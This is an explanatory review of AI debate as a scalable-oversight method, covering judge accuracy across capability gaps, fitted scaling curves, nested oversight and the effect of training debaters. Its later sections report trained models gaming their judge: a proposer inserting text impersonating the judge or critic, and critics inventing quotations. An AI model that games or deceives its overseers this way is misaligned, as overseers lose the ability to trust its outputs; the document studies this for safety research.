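Gemma 7B, the weakest judge that Kenton and colleagues tested, fits the idea loosely, since it gained nothing from debate even when the debaters had plenty of information it lacked. Gemma-3-4B fits better, because debate made it clearly less accurate. But its final accuracy of 47.5% is close to the 50% it would get by guessing, or by always picking the debater in the same position, since Carro and colleagues showed each debate in both orders. It looks more like the judge failed to follow the debate than like the dishonest debater learned to exploit its biases.

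A judge that gains nothing from debate isn't necessarily below the minimum either. The gpt-oss-20B judge had no detectable gain, but without help it labelled answers better than the Qwen judge that gained 14 points. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how well the judge labels answers without help.

### Training a weak judge

If there is a minimum, training may help a weak judge reach it. *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* (2024) describes an experiment on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects such as chemistry, law and history. Each debate set the right answer against the most plausible wrong one, and the judge saw the same question as the debaters. The experimenters fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained it further) on 500 debates between copies of GPT-4o, along with the correct answers. They trained a comparison judge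 on the same 500 questions without the debates.

On 1,000 test questions, the comparison judge scored 69.2%. The judge trained on debates scored 73.2%, or 75.2% when the debaters used best-of-4 sampling. Without this training, GPT-3.5 didn't beat the comparison judge, whichever debaters it judged. The 500 training examples are unlikely to have taught it much chemistry or law, so it probably learned something about how to use a debate. If judges need a minimum ability, that ability seems to include a skill that training can improve and that a model's size or benchmark score might not reflect.

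The skill may not carry over to other debaters. When the training debates came from models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the experiment found no benefit, possibly because the judge had learned to ignore them. The judge trained on GPT-4o debates was more accurate with higher-rated debaters, but a commenter worried that it might have judged debates between weaker models badly only because they looked less like its training data.

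Charlie George replied that an untrained judge gave the debaters roughly the same ratings, and expected that training a separate judge for each debater would produce much the same graph. That test would be worth running because, if the commenter is right, debaters stronger than GPT-4o would also be unfamiliar to the judge, and the judge's accuracy could start falling instead of continuing its measured rise.

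The experiment also repeated the debates with other models, training each judge in the same way. The accuracies show why a single number for the gap isn't enough:

| Judge | No debate | Debaters are copies of the judge's base model | Debaters are GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.2% | 69.8% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.0% | 77.7% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 82.9% (gain not significant) | same pairing |

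When the debaters are copies of the judge's base model, the gap in general capability is about zero, but the error rate is 30% for GPT-3.5, 22% for GPT-4o mini and 17% for GPT-4o. Giving the GPT-3.5 judge GPT-4o debaters widens the gap and lowers the error rate from 30% to 27%. If GPT-4o fills both roles, replacing the judge with GPT-3.5 also widens the gap, but raises the error rate from 17% to 27%. The questions are the same in every case, so differences in difficulty can't explain these results. A curve that predicted them would need the judge's ability and the debaters' ability as separate inputs.

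## How is a curve fitted across the gap, and what does it predict?

In 2025, Engels and colleagues built a fit that takes the judge's ability and the debaters' ability as separate inputs. They built it for debate and three other contests between an overseer and a system trying to defeat it, and used it to predict how often oversight succeeds when the system is 400 rating points ahead of the overseer, a wider gap than any they tested. For debate, they predicted a 51.7% success rate.

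### Two ratings for every model

The experiment used 15 language models. Each one judged debates by every model, including itself, for 225 pairings. In each debate, two copies of the debater model took opposite sides of a question and argued for three rounds. The judge won if its verdict was right. Otherwise, the debaters won as a pair.

Scoring the debaters as a pair is a little odd, because one of them argues for the right answer. A high debater rating therefore means that debates between two copies of a model tend to end in wrong verdicts, not that the model argues well.

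Engels and colleagues then gave each model two Elo ratings, one as a judge and one as a debater. They chose the ratings that made the observed results most likely under the Elo formula. This reduces the 225 win rates to 30 numbers and allows for a model that is good at judging but bad at misleading a judge, or the reverse.

To see how these ratings change with general ability, Engels and colleagues plotted them against each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models and vote for the better one. The models listed in their online summary range from Llama 3.2 3B, with an Arena rating of 1,103, to ChatGPT-4o, with 1,377. All are now several generations old.

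### Two flat stretches and a slope

Engels and colleagues expected each plot to have a particular shape. Write g for a model's Arena rating and D for its rating as a judge or debater. Then

D(g) = D₁ if g ≤ g₁

D(g) = D₁ + α(g − g₁) if g₁ < g < g₂

D(g) = D₂ if g ≥ g₂

Below g₁, a model is too weak to play the game, so small improvements in general ability make no difference. The paper's example is a toddler who can't make legal chess moves. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra Arena point adds α points to the model's rating in the game. Above g₂, the model plays as well as anyone can, like an adult playing tic-tac-toe, so being smarter doesn't help.

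They call this the double-ReLU model. ReLU(x) is a function from machine learning that equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the three lines above are the same as

D(g) = D₁ + α[ReLU(g − g₁) − ReLU(g − g₂)]

The first ReLU starts the climb at g₁ and the second cancels it from g₂ onwards.

They checked the curve's shape on a counting game where two players take turns saying one to four consecutive numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then ending each turn on 6, 11, 16 and 21. Each model wrote a program to play the game. The weakest models' programs often broke the rules. Among mid-range models, those with higher Arena ratings wrote programs that played better, and the best models' programs all played about equally well. The results therefore showed all three stretches of the curve, in a game simple enough that the tested models ranged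 from incompetence to perfect play.

With debate there was no guarantee of seeing all three, and a curve with more bends always fits the same data at least as well. Engels and colleagues chose between shapes with the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2(k − ln L)

The AIC of a shape is 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of adjustable parameters and L is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting version of that shape. The shape with the lowest AIC is chosen. A straight line has two parameters, a line with one flat stretch has three, and the full double ReLU has four. Each extra parameter adds 2 to the score, so it lowers the AIC only if it raises ln L by more than 1, making the data more than about 2.7 times as likely. Suppose a straight line has ln L = −20 and the full shape has ln L = −19.2. Their scores are 44 and 46.4, so the straight line is chosen even though it fits slightly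 worse.

The candidate curves didn't include a flat line, which has only one parameter. This matters for debate because one of the two debate curves was nearly flat.

### The debaters' line barely moves

For debate, Engels and colleagues took 20 questions from each of four datasets. The main results come from TruthfulQA, whose questions tempt people into common misconceptions. Judges with higher Arena ratings were better at picking the right side, but debaters' ratings in the game stayed roughly constant as their Arena ratings rose. Results were similar on QuALITY and on PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the curves were mostly flat. But in the other three games, systems with more general ability were better at defeating oversight, and in one of them, which involved hiding backdoors in code, they improved faster than their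 overseers.

The debate results are similar to Khan's for the judge but not for the debaters, although Engels and colleagues called them similar, and very promising, in their summary. Khan's team found that judges made fewer mistakes when the debaters were better, which would make the debaters' line slope downwards on this scoring. The line is instead flat, which is closer to what Kenton's team found on closed tasks such as logic and mathematics.

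The double ReLU assumes that ability never hurts, so a downward slope doesn't fit it well. In another version of the paper, Engels and colleagues replaced slightly negative slopes with zero because they believed the true slopes were flat. That assumption is sensible for a game like hiding backdoors, but for debate it rules out what the protocol's supporters hope for, which is that stronger debaters expose each other's errors.

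Small differences in this slope change the prediction a lot. Suppose, with invented ratings, that a judge is rated 100 and the debaters 0, so the judge is right 64% of the time. Now keep the judge and bring in debaters who are 400 Arena points better:

| Slope of the debaters' line (α) | New debater rating | Predicted judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | −100 | 76% |
| 0 | 0 | 64% |
| 0.25 | 100 | 50% |
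| 0.5 | 200 | 36% |

A slope of a quarter of a point gives an error rate of 24% in one direction and 50% in the other. Twenty questions per dataset is not much data for telling those slopes apart, since a single question changes the error rate in any one pairing by five percentage points.

The rising judge line is easier to believe, but it doesn't show that the debates helped. On TruthfulQA nothing was hidden from the judge, and a better model can reject many popular misconceptions without hearing any arguments. One reader of the online summary asked whether the judge's own resistance to deception limits debate. It does if the debaters' line really is flat, because then only the judge's ability can change the formula's result.

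### Crossing a large gap in small steps

Developers might be able to use nested oversight instead of relying on a weak judge to oversee a much stronger system directly. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that works, the second model becomes trusted and oversees a third, and so on up to the system that people wanted to oversee.

The chain works only if every step does. If the steps are independent, their success probabilities multiply, so five steps at 90% each give

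0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

or 59%. Getting 90% for the whole chain would take about 98% at each step. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite a US safety goal for nuclear reactors of less than one core-damage accident in 10,000 years of operation. A five-step chain that failed one time in 10,000 would need steps that each failed about one time in 50,000.

Smaller steps make each contest easier for the overseer to win, but the overseer must win more of them. The table shows this tradeoff for a hypothetical game in which the overseer beats an equally able opponent 91% of the time, each Arena point adds one rating point for both the overseer and the opponent, and the total gap is 400 points.

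| Number of steps | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% |
| 5 | 86% | 48% |
| 20 | 90% | 12% |

Two steps is best here. Twenty is much worse, because even an overseer facing its equal loses 9% of the time, and that risk accumulates over twenty steps. Engels and colleagues used this kind of calculation to find the best number of steps for a wide range of games. They showed that the ideal step is about 174 Arena points when the overseer has an overwhelming advantage and the two slopes equal 1. A single step is best if the opponent would beat an equally able overseer more often than not.

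Engels and colleagues report that for debate the best number of steps grows with the gap, so their fitted debaters' line presumably slopes upwards a little. Small steps help when a slightly stronger opponent is easier to handle than a much stronger one. If the line were exactly flat, there would be no reason to nest, because the first small step would be as risky as crossing the whole gap at once, and every later step would add another chance to fail.

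### What 51.7% means

Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines and the best number of steps to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 Arena points. The estimates ranged from 51.7% for debate to 9.4% for Wargames, a simulated attempt by an AI to escape from a company.

Debate has the highest predicted success rate of the four games, at 51.7%, but comparing the rates is misleading. A judge who flips a coin is right 50% of the time, whereas an overseer acting at random would almost never win the other games. Debate's rate is therefore only 1.7 percentage points above guessing, out of a possible 50, and its predicted error rate is 48.3%. Engels and colleagues note the 50% floor and say it is why debate's predicted success levels off there.

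The Elo formula has no floor at 50%, though. It put the judge at 36% in the table of slopes above, and with a wide enough gap its prediction would fall almost to zero. The prediction stays near 50% only while the debaters' line is close to flat. The Engels et al. summary describes success in their games as falling to about zero beyond a gap of 1,000 points, while debate levels off in the final paper, so the long-range forecast evidently depends on details of the fit. A hard floor at 50% wouldn't quite solve this, because judges can do worse than chance, as Carro's human judges did before their debates.

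The 400-point gap may also have little effect on the result. If the debaters' line were exactly flat, making them 400 points stronger wouldn't change the predicted accuracy, so a prediction near 50% would mean that the starting judge was already about that bad against any debater. As with other measures of the gap, a difference in points doesn't show how good the judge is.

The tested models span only 274 Arena points, so no pairing had a gap of 400. Among the 14 models whose ratings the summary lists, only eight pairings had debaters 200 or more points above the judge. In more than half of all pairings, the judge was at least as strong as the debaters.

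Papers that cite the result tend to omit these qualifications. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) repeats, apparently from this work, that oversight success declines sharply once a system is several hundred Elo points ahead of its overseer, but doesn't mention the chance floor or how much the games differed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists the findings that oversight success falls as the capability gap grows and that stronger debaters modestly raise AI judges' accuracy. For debate, these findings imply opposite effects, since using stronger debaters is one way to widen the gap. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) treats the curves as empirical relationships that need a theory of how to allocate oversight, and proposes one. None of these papers replicates the result, which would be more useful than citing it again. A replication could use current models and more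 questions, and include a flat line among the candidate shapes.

### The assumptions behind the forecast

For debate, the most worrying assumption is that prompted models show how well a system can deceive. Engels and colleagues prompted models to play their roles but didn't train them to win, partly because they couldn't fine-tune the proprietary ones. They acknowledge that this may understate what a truly adversarial model could do. The debaters' line might be flat only because better models don't try harder to defend a wrong answer when merely prompted to. If training increased the line's slope by half a point per Arena point, the judge's accuracy in the example above would fall from 64% to 36%.

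They also assumed, for the 400-point estimates, that neither side's rating levels off. This drops the flat stretches that the double ReLU was designed to describe, and extends the sloping parts in a straight line beyond the tested models. A nested chain would rely on this heavily in its upper steps, where the judges are stronger than any judge in the data. If judges stopped improving there but debaters didn't, those steps would be less reliable than the fit suggests. (Whether a fit like this could find such a bend before the data reach it is a separate problem.)

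The Arena ratings are less of a concern, although they are noisy. Voters reward replies they like, which isn't the same as rewarding intelligence, and Engels and colleagues suspect this explains why some models were out of place in the counting game. Random errors in a horizontal axis make fitted slopes shallower than the true ones. Only very large errors could make a steep line look flat, but the slopes that matter here are small.

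Multiplying success rates across steps also assumes that the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues simulated only single steps, and they warn that real steps might depend on each other in ways that compound errors or reduce them. Suppose each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time on its own. Multiplying gives the chain a 59% chance of success. If all five models share one blind spot and always fail together, the chain succeeds 90% of the time. If no two steps ever fail on the same occasion, it succeeds only 50% of the time. Nobody has measured where a real chain would fall in that range.

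Multiplying also assumes that a single verdict settles a whole step. A developer who used debate to train or check the next model would run thousands of debates. If the judge's mistakes were random, the overall result could be far more reliable than any one verdict. But if a model needed only one wrong verdict to get something harmful approved, a step could be much less reliable than 90%. There is little evidence from actual use to compare the forecast with. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there is no documented case of a frontier AI lab using a scalable oversight protocol of this kind in production.

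### Smaller steps don't make the questions easier

Nested oversight shrinks the gap between each judge and its debaters, but the fit provides no evidence that this also makes oversight reliable on hard questions. Engels and colleagues kept the game fixed and varied the players, so every pairing drew its questions from the same pool. The success probability at each step depends only on two ratings. Splitting a 400-point gap into four smaller gaps changes those ratings, but the formula has no term for question difficulty.

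Suppose a company builds a chain of five judges to check whether a 300-page proof is sound. The early judges can practise on short proofs, but the last one has to judge the full proof. A tiny capability gap between that judge and the debaters doesn't help if the debaters find the proof as hard to follow as the judge does.

A 90% success rate from easier questions therefore can't be assumed to hold for the last step. If the first four steps succeed 90% of the time and the last one 60%, because its questions are harder, the chain's success rate falls from 59% to 39%. Adding more judges in between wouldn't raise that 60% if the difficulty comes from the proof. In the double ReLU, harder questions could move g₁ to the right, so that a judge that was well onto the slope is back on the lower flat stretch, where it can't follow the debate at all. Estimating how far g₁ moves would require data in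 which the questions get harder while the judge and the debaters stay the same.

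## How does judge error change as questions get harder?

The clearest figures come from Arnesen, Rein and Michael, whose judge was right in 82.5% of debates on easier questions and 65.7% on harder ones, so its error rate roughly doubled from 17.5% to 34.3%. The implications for even harder questions depend on what "harder" means.

### Four kinds of difficulty

A question can be hard only for the judge, as when Khan and colleagues hid the story that contained the answer. This kind of difficulty depends on the setup as well as the question. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used the same dataset but gave human judges up to five minutes with the story, plus some relevant quotations. When judges had only a weak incentive to abstain, they were right on 75% of questions without arguments and 72% after reading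 arguments and counterarguments from both sides, which was not a significant difference. Khan's human judges, who couldn't open the story, gained 28 points from debate.

A question can be hard because neither debater can work out the answer. It can also be hard because it takes many steps to argue, even if each step is easy. An example is whether a 500-line expenses claim adds up.

A wrong answer can also be hard to refute. Suppose a debater defends a design for a perpetual motion machine with a hundred gears and ten pages of calculations. Its opponent knows from the conservation of energy that the machine can't work, so the question isn't hard for the debaters. But if the judge asks which calculation is wrong, the opponent may not be able to find it.

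Only this last kind of difficulty bears directly on obfuscated arguments, which work because the opponent can't feasibly find the flaw. The other kinds also cause errors, but a better-informed judge, better debaters or a longer debate might fix them. Researchers could collect questions that get steadily harder in these other ways and plot a smooth error curve without ever including an argument that the opponent couldn't refute. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not generalise to the complex tasks where oversight matters most, because their questions were hard due to specialist content and didn't need long chains of reasoning.

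### Training debaters on hidden stories

Arnesen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, to debate hard questions from QuALITY. Each debate had two rounds, and both sides wrote at the same time. The story was again hidden from the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the team had fine-tuned on human verdicts.

The researchers first fine-tuned the debater on transcripts of earlier debates by humans and GPT-4 models, then had it debate copies of itself. On each turn, one side wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each. A version's score was the judge's final confidence in that side's answer, averaged over all the debates that included that version. Training made the model more likely to write the version with the higher score. For two speeches with scores c₁ and c₂, the target was

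preference for speech 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(c₁ − c₂)))

If the two speeches score 0.8 and 0.6, the target preference is about 80%. The standard method, direct preference optimisation, uses only which speech was better, so it would treat this pair the same as one with scores of 0.99 and 0.01. The debater's training signal didn't use the correct answers.

During self-play training, the model's predicted win rate against an average version from the run rose from 31% to 67% on 433 test questions. Judge accuracy, measured in debates between two copies of the same version, rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more persuasive, but their training did not make the judge more accurate. The debaters' win rates had a 0.98 correlation with their win rates under an untrained GPT-4o judge, which suggests that they hadn't just learned the quirks of one judge.

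The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, which probably explains much of the gain. Rebuttals seem to have mattered little, since the judge was equally accurate after one round and after two. Arnesen and colleagues warn that stronger models might still confuse the judge, for example with obfuscated arguments. Their debaters were much weaker models than the judge and had an advantage only because they could read the story.

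The team compared debate with three kinds of consultancy on easy and hard questions:

| What the judge read | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% | 16.8 |
| Two opposing consultants, side by side | 82.2% | 62.0% | 20.2 |
| Two opposing consultants, scored separately | 79.2% | 59.3% | 19.9 |
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% | 16.8 |

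Accuracy fell by 17 to 20 points from easy to hard questions under every protocol, so most of the fall isn't specific to debate. Debate's lead over side-by-side consultants was 0.3 points on easy questions and 3.7 on hard ones, but this difference could be noise because there were only about 147 hard questions.

Judge accuracy rose with debater skill in both groups (p < 0.0001 in each). Arnesen and colleagues see this as support for debate with more powerful models, because gains only on easy questions would have suggested that debate works only for simple ones. That inference is reasonable, but it concerns stronger debaters on questions of roughly fixed difficulty, so it doesn't show how quickly errors increase as questions get harder.

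### How the questions were sorted

The researchers sorted the questions by asking the debater, before self-play, which answer it wanted to defend. It chose the right answer on 66% of them. They called those questions easy and the rest hard.

This mainly measures difficulty for the debater, not how long the right answer takes to argue or whether the opponent can refute the wrong one. It is also an imperfect test of knowledge, because the researchers had trained the model to defend answers it was given, not to choose between them. The model may have picked the answer that looked easier to defend. If so, the hard group would contain the questions where the wrong answer looked easier to defend, and some of the fall in judge accuracy is unsurprising.

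Sorting by a single choice between two answers also puts lucky guesses in the easy group. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the model either knew the answer or flipped a coin. To be right 66% of the time, it would have to know 32% of the answers and guess the other 68%, getting half of those right. About half of the "easy" questions would then be as hard as the "hard" ones. The judge would need about 100% accuracy on the questions the model knew to average 82.5% on the easy group. The true difference in judge accuracy between known and unknown questions would be 34 points, twice the measured difference.

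### One step further

As an illustration, take the two accuracies at face value and ask what would happen on questions that are harder again by the same amount. Let d be 0 for the easy group and 1 for the hard group, and let a be judge accuracy as a fraction. Three simple curves pass exactly through both points:

Straight line: a = 0.825 − 0.168d

Logistic curve: ln(a / (1 − a)) = 1.55 − 0.90d

Decay towards the chance floor: a = 0.5 + 0.325 × 0.483^d

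| Curve | One further step (d = 2) | Two further steps (d = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 49% | 32% |
| Logistic curve | 44% | 24% |
| Decay towards the chance floor | 58% | 54% |

The three curves predict an error rate of 51%, 56% or 42% after one more step, and 68%, 76% or 46% after two. Each curve has two adjustable numbers and there are only two data points, so all three fit perfectly and the data can't be used to choose between them.

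Choosing a curve therefore means assuming something about how judges fail. The decay curve assumes that a judge who can't follow the debate ends up guessing. The other two let accuracy fall well below 50%, which would mean that hard questions systematically mislead the judge. Either could happen, and which one does may depend on the set of questions.

Sampling error adds more uncertainty. If each question counts once, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points for the easy group and 8 for the hard group. The straight line's prediction for the next step then has a margin of about 16 points, which is wider than the range of the three predictions.

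A third group of questions would help only if researchers knew how much harder it was. Suppose the judge scored 55% on it. That would fit the logistic curve if the group was half a step harder than the hard group, the straight line if it was about two thirds of a step harder, and the decay curve if it was about one and a half steps harder. So researchers need a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the judge's error rate.

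### Putting difficulty on a scale

Educational testing has a standard way of measuring difficulty, called item response theory. In its simplest version, a test-taker with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

This is the Elo formula with the question as the opponent, and one unit of θ or β equals about 174 Elo points. Researchers can estimate all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of who answered which questions correctly.

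In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated question difficulty from the recorded answers of thousands of language models on six benchmarks. These estimates correlated only weakly with most human measures of difficulty. The strongest correlation was 0.56, with answer length on MATH, a set of competition problems. On MMLU-Pro, questions with longer answers tended to be slightly easier for models (−0.28). The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty on one set of maths problems (0.49) but not on MATH (−0.08).

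The ordering also changes as models improve. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used problems from an American school maths competition whose difficulty for students was already known. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity, before it wrote anything, to predict how often it would succeed. As they raised the model's reasoning effort, the correlation between this predicted difficulty and difficulty for students fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. The model's successes also became harder to predict, with the rank correlation between predicted and actual success rates falling from 0.58 to 0.40. Error curves for human and AI judges may therefore need different difficulty scales, and the AI scale may have to be re-estimated for each new model.

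*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each question on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, several kinds of knowledge and volume, instead of giving it a single difficulty score. Ten simple sums are harder to get all right than one, but they score higher only on volume, because no sum needs more mathematical skill. In the paper's example, a system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) will probably fail a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because its second ability is too low. This approach predicted success on individual questions better than several less interpretable methods, especially on new benchmarks. But the scales describe what it takes to answer a question, so measuring how hard it is to refute a wrong answer would require a separate scale.

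Developers who want to use debate on unanswered questions would also have to estimate difficulty without an answer key. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) tried something close to this, using only features of the task. The rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.40 when the predictor had seen other tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.23 on a benchmark it had never seen. Prediction can work better within one benchmark. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites an earlier model that, given a success and a failure on unseen programming tasks, would rank them correctly 84% of the time. Extrapolating debate error requires predicting difficulty on tasks unlike the ones with data, which is harder.

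Judges trained on easy questions may also do poorly on hard ones. Kordi and colleagues divided each benchmark into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Improvements were mostly limited to nearby levels, and models tested far from their training level sometimes did worse than before training. But those models were learning to answer questions, and a judge only has to evaluate answers. Kordi and colleagues mention an earlier study by Sun and colleagues in which models trained to score answers did transfer from easy questions to hard ones. The ten-level experiment would be worth repeating with debate judges.

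### Hard questions that have answers

Even with a good scale, researchers can place a hard question on it only if they have an answer they trust. They trust an answer because somebody proved it, ran a program that checks it, or found the passage that settles it. An honest debater can show the judge the same decisive evidence. Questions without such evidence are more likely to lack a trusted answer and to be hard to debate.

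Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 hard questions have a short decisive argument, and judges err on 10% of those and 40% of the rest. The true error rate is 31%. If researchers can find trusted answers for 80% of the questions with a decisive argument but only 10% of the others, they will measure an error rate of 17% on the questions they can check. If only 100 out of 1,000 questions in a harder set have a decisive argument and the other percentages stay the same, the true rate rises to 37% and the measured rate to 26%. The measured rate is too low both times, but it rises by 9 points while the true rate rises by 6, so adding a fixed safety margin wouldn't correct it.

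Kenton, Janzer and colleagues acknowledge that tasks without clear answers may behave differently from the mathematics problems they used.

On questions with trusted answers, judge error also depends on which wrong answers the judge hears. Most experiments assign a debater to argue for the wrong answer, so debaters often defend answers they would never have given. Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant defends the answer it chooses. The consultant chose correctly on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of closed questions and 71% of questions with images. Judges were less accurate when the consultant had chosen a wrong answer than when it had been assigned one.

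Kenton and colleagues suggest that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average, whereas sides are assigned regardless of difficulty. That seems likely, though the model may also argue better for answers it believes. Either way, an average over assigned sides understates the judge's error rate when the strong model is wrong, which is when a developer most needs the judge. Adding an opponent made the judge much more accurate in those cases, but somewhat less accurate when the model was right.

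### Questions that are bad for debate

In theory, debate fails on some questions even when both debaters know everything relevant and never lie. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a simplified game in which the world is a list of facts and the right answer depends on some of them. Each argument reveals one fact. The judge starts with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly on each fact, but ignores that debaters may have chosen the facts strategically. After N arguments from each side, the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's belief wins.

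If the answer depends on at most N facts, the judge's error is zero, because either debater can reveal all of them without help. One more fact can raise the error to its maximum in the worst case. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question on which debate does badly.

**Unfair questions** need a longer argument on one side than on the other. Suppose the question is whether all ten bolts on a bridge are sound, and the judge initially gives each bolt a 50% chance of being sound. If each debater can make five arguments, the honest one can show that five bolts are sound, while the other says nothing relevant. The judge then believes there is a 1 in 32 chance that all ten are sound, even though they are. If one bolt were loose, an honest debater could win by pointing to it, so this question is harder to debate honestly when all the bolts are sound.

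**Unstable debates** stay undecided until the end. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of people voted yes in a secret ballot. The judge may learn nothing about the answer until it has seen the last vote. If it expects almost everyone to have voted no, each yes vote completely changes its mind, and whoever speaks last has a large advantage.

**Stalling** works when objections are easier to raise than to answer. Suppose each debater can make ten arguments, and the honest one needs four to make its case and two to answer each misleading objection. The honest debater can answer three objections and still make its case, but it can't answer a fourth. Doubling the length of the debate wouldn't help if the opponent had enough objections to use up the extra arguments.

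Swapping the order in which the debaters speak provides a partial check that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Kovařík and Carey show that if the swap makes a big difference to who wins, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. The absence of a difference proves little, because on some unfair questions in their model the judge reaches the same wrong answer whoever speaks first.

Debate also does well on some long questions. If each further fact matters half as much as the one before, the judge can get close to the truth without hearing every fact. For one such class of questions, Kovařík and Carey prove that the error is at most L / 2^⌊√N⌋, where L limits how much the answer can vary, N is the number of arguments per side, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Going from 4 arguments per side to 16 lowers this bound from L/4 to L/16.

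A single difficulty scale would combine all these cases. Two questions that each depend on 20 facts could have very different error rates, and ten more arguments might correct the judge's errors on one but not the other. If the mix of question types changes as questions get harder, the average error can follow a curve that doesn't describe any one type.

The model mostly concerns questions that take a long time to argue. Its debaters already know every fact, so they always know how to answer a misleading point and fail only when they run out of turns. By contrast, a debater with unlimited turns could still lose to an obfuscated argument if they couldn't find its flaw.

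## Do the trends survive training debaters to win?

Most of the error rates so far come from models that experimenters only prompted to argue. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, and training can change the judge error rate even if the questions, the judge and the debaters' general ability stay the same. A trained model can often make winning arguments that a prompted model would almost never write.

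Suppose a debater uses some trick in one of every 10,000 debates, and the trick always fools the judge. An experimenter who runs 500 debates has about a 5% chance of seeing it. Suppose also that each round of training doubles the odds that the debater uses the trick. After 14 rounds the debater uses it in 62% of debates, and after 20 rounds in 99%. The experimenter could not have predicted this rise from the error rate before training. Carro and colleagues acknowledge a related limit on their results, which describe average claims and not the worst claims a debater could find.

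Nobody has yet remeasured the earlier error curves with trained debaters across a range of capability gaps. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* found that training helped the judge slightly in debates about stories hidden from the judge, while earlier training at Anthropic had no strong effect. In some of the 2026 experiments, which let the debater choose its own answer, the judge's verdicts got much worse.

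### A critic against a fixed judge

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both proposer and critic on competition mathematics. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they never updated. It voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

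By itself, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

To track the quality of the verdicts, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0.

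Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts 63 of the right answers and 6 of the 30 wrong ones is 87% accurate, with an MCC of 0.69. If the proposer then learns to exploit the judge, so that the judge accepts 68 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones, accuracy falls only to 74%, but the MCC falls to 0.29.

Without a critic, the judge's MCC declined steadily. The proposer learned to insert passages impersonating the judge or a critic, and 30% of the way through training it did this in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. It approved more and more solutions, while the share that were right peaked and then fell.

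With a critic, the MCC held up for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the team trained on the true answers. The critic therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap to training on true answers. That is only about two percentage points. The researchers care more about how long the accuracy lasted, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

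Slower learning may explain some of this. For debate, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the proposer. But slower learning probably doesn't explain all of it, because accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training, and after that neither role showed clear improvement against earlier and later versions of the other.

The runs without a critic are hard to explain with any curve that depends only on the capability gap. Late in training, the proposer was getting worse at solving the problems while the judge stayed the same. The gap between their solve rates was therefore shrinking, but the judge's verdicts kept getting worse.

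Training also overrode the prompts. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and another told it to present the strongest evidence against every solution, but after training both critics nitpicked in the same way. When the team told the proposer to give wrong answers, training overrode that instruction too, and accuracy reached a similar peak. An error rate measured on prompted debaters partly reflects the prompt, and training may remove the prompt's effect.

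### Weaker judges

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The proposer exploited this judge faster, and a single critique protected it less well. Letting the proposer answer the critique raised accuracy almost to the level of the standard judge with one critique.

The transcripts were less encouraging. Critics facing the weak judge made up quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. Proposers responded by writing in capital letters and making accusations of their own.

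A judge can be weak in itself or weak compared with the debaters, and this experiment doesn't separate the two. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate them by training one model at a time, without a critic. The models were two Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on school-level word problems against several fixed judges. If the capability gap determines how quickly a model learns to hack its judge, a judge further ahead of the model should take longer to hack.

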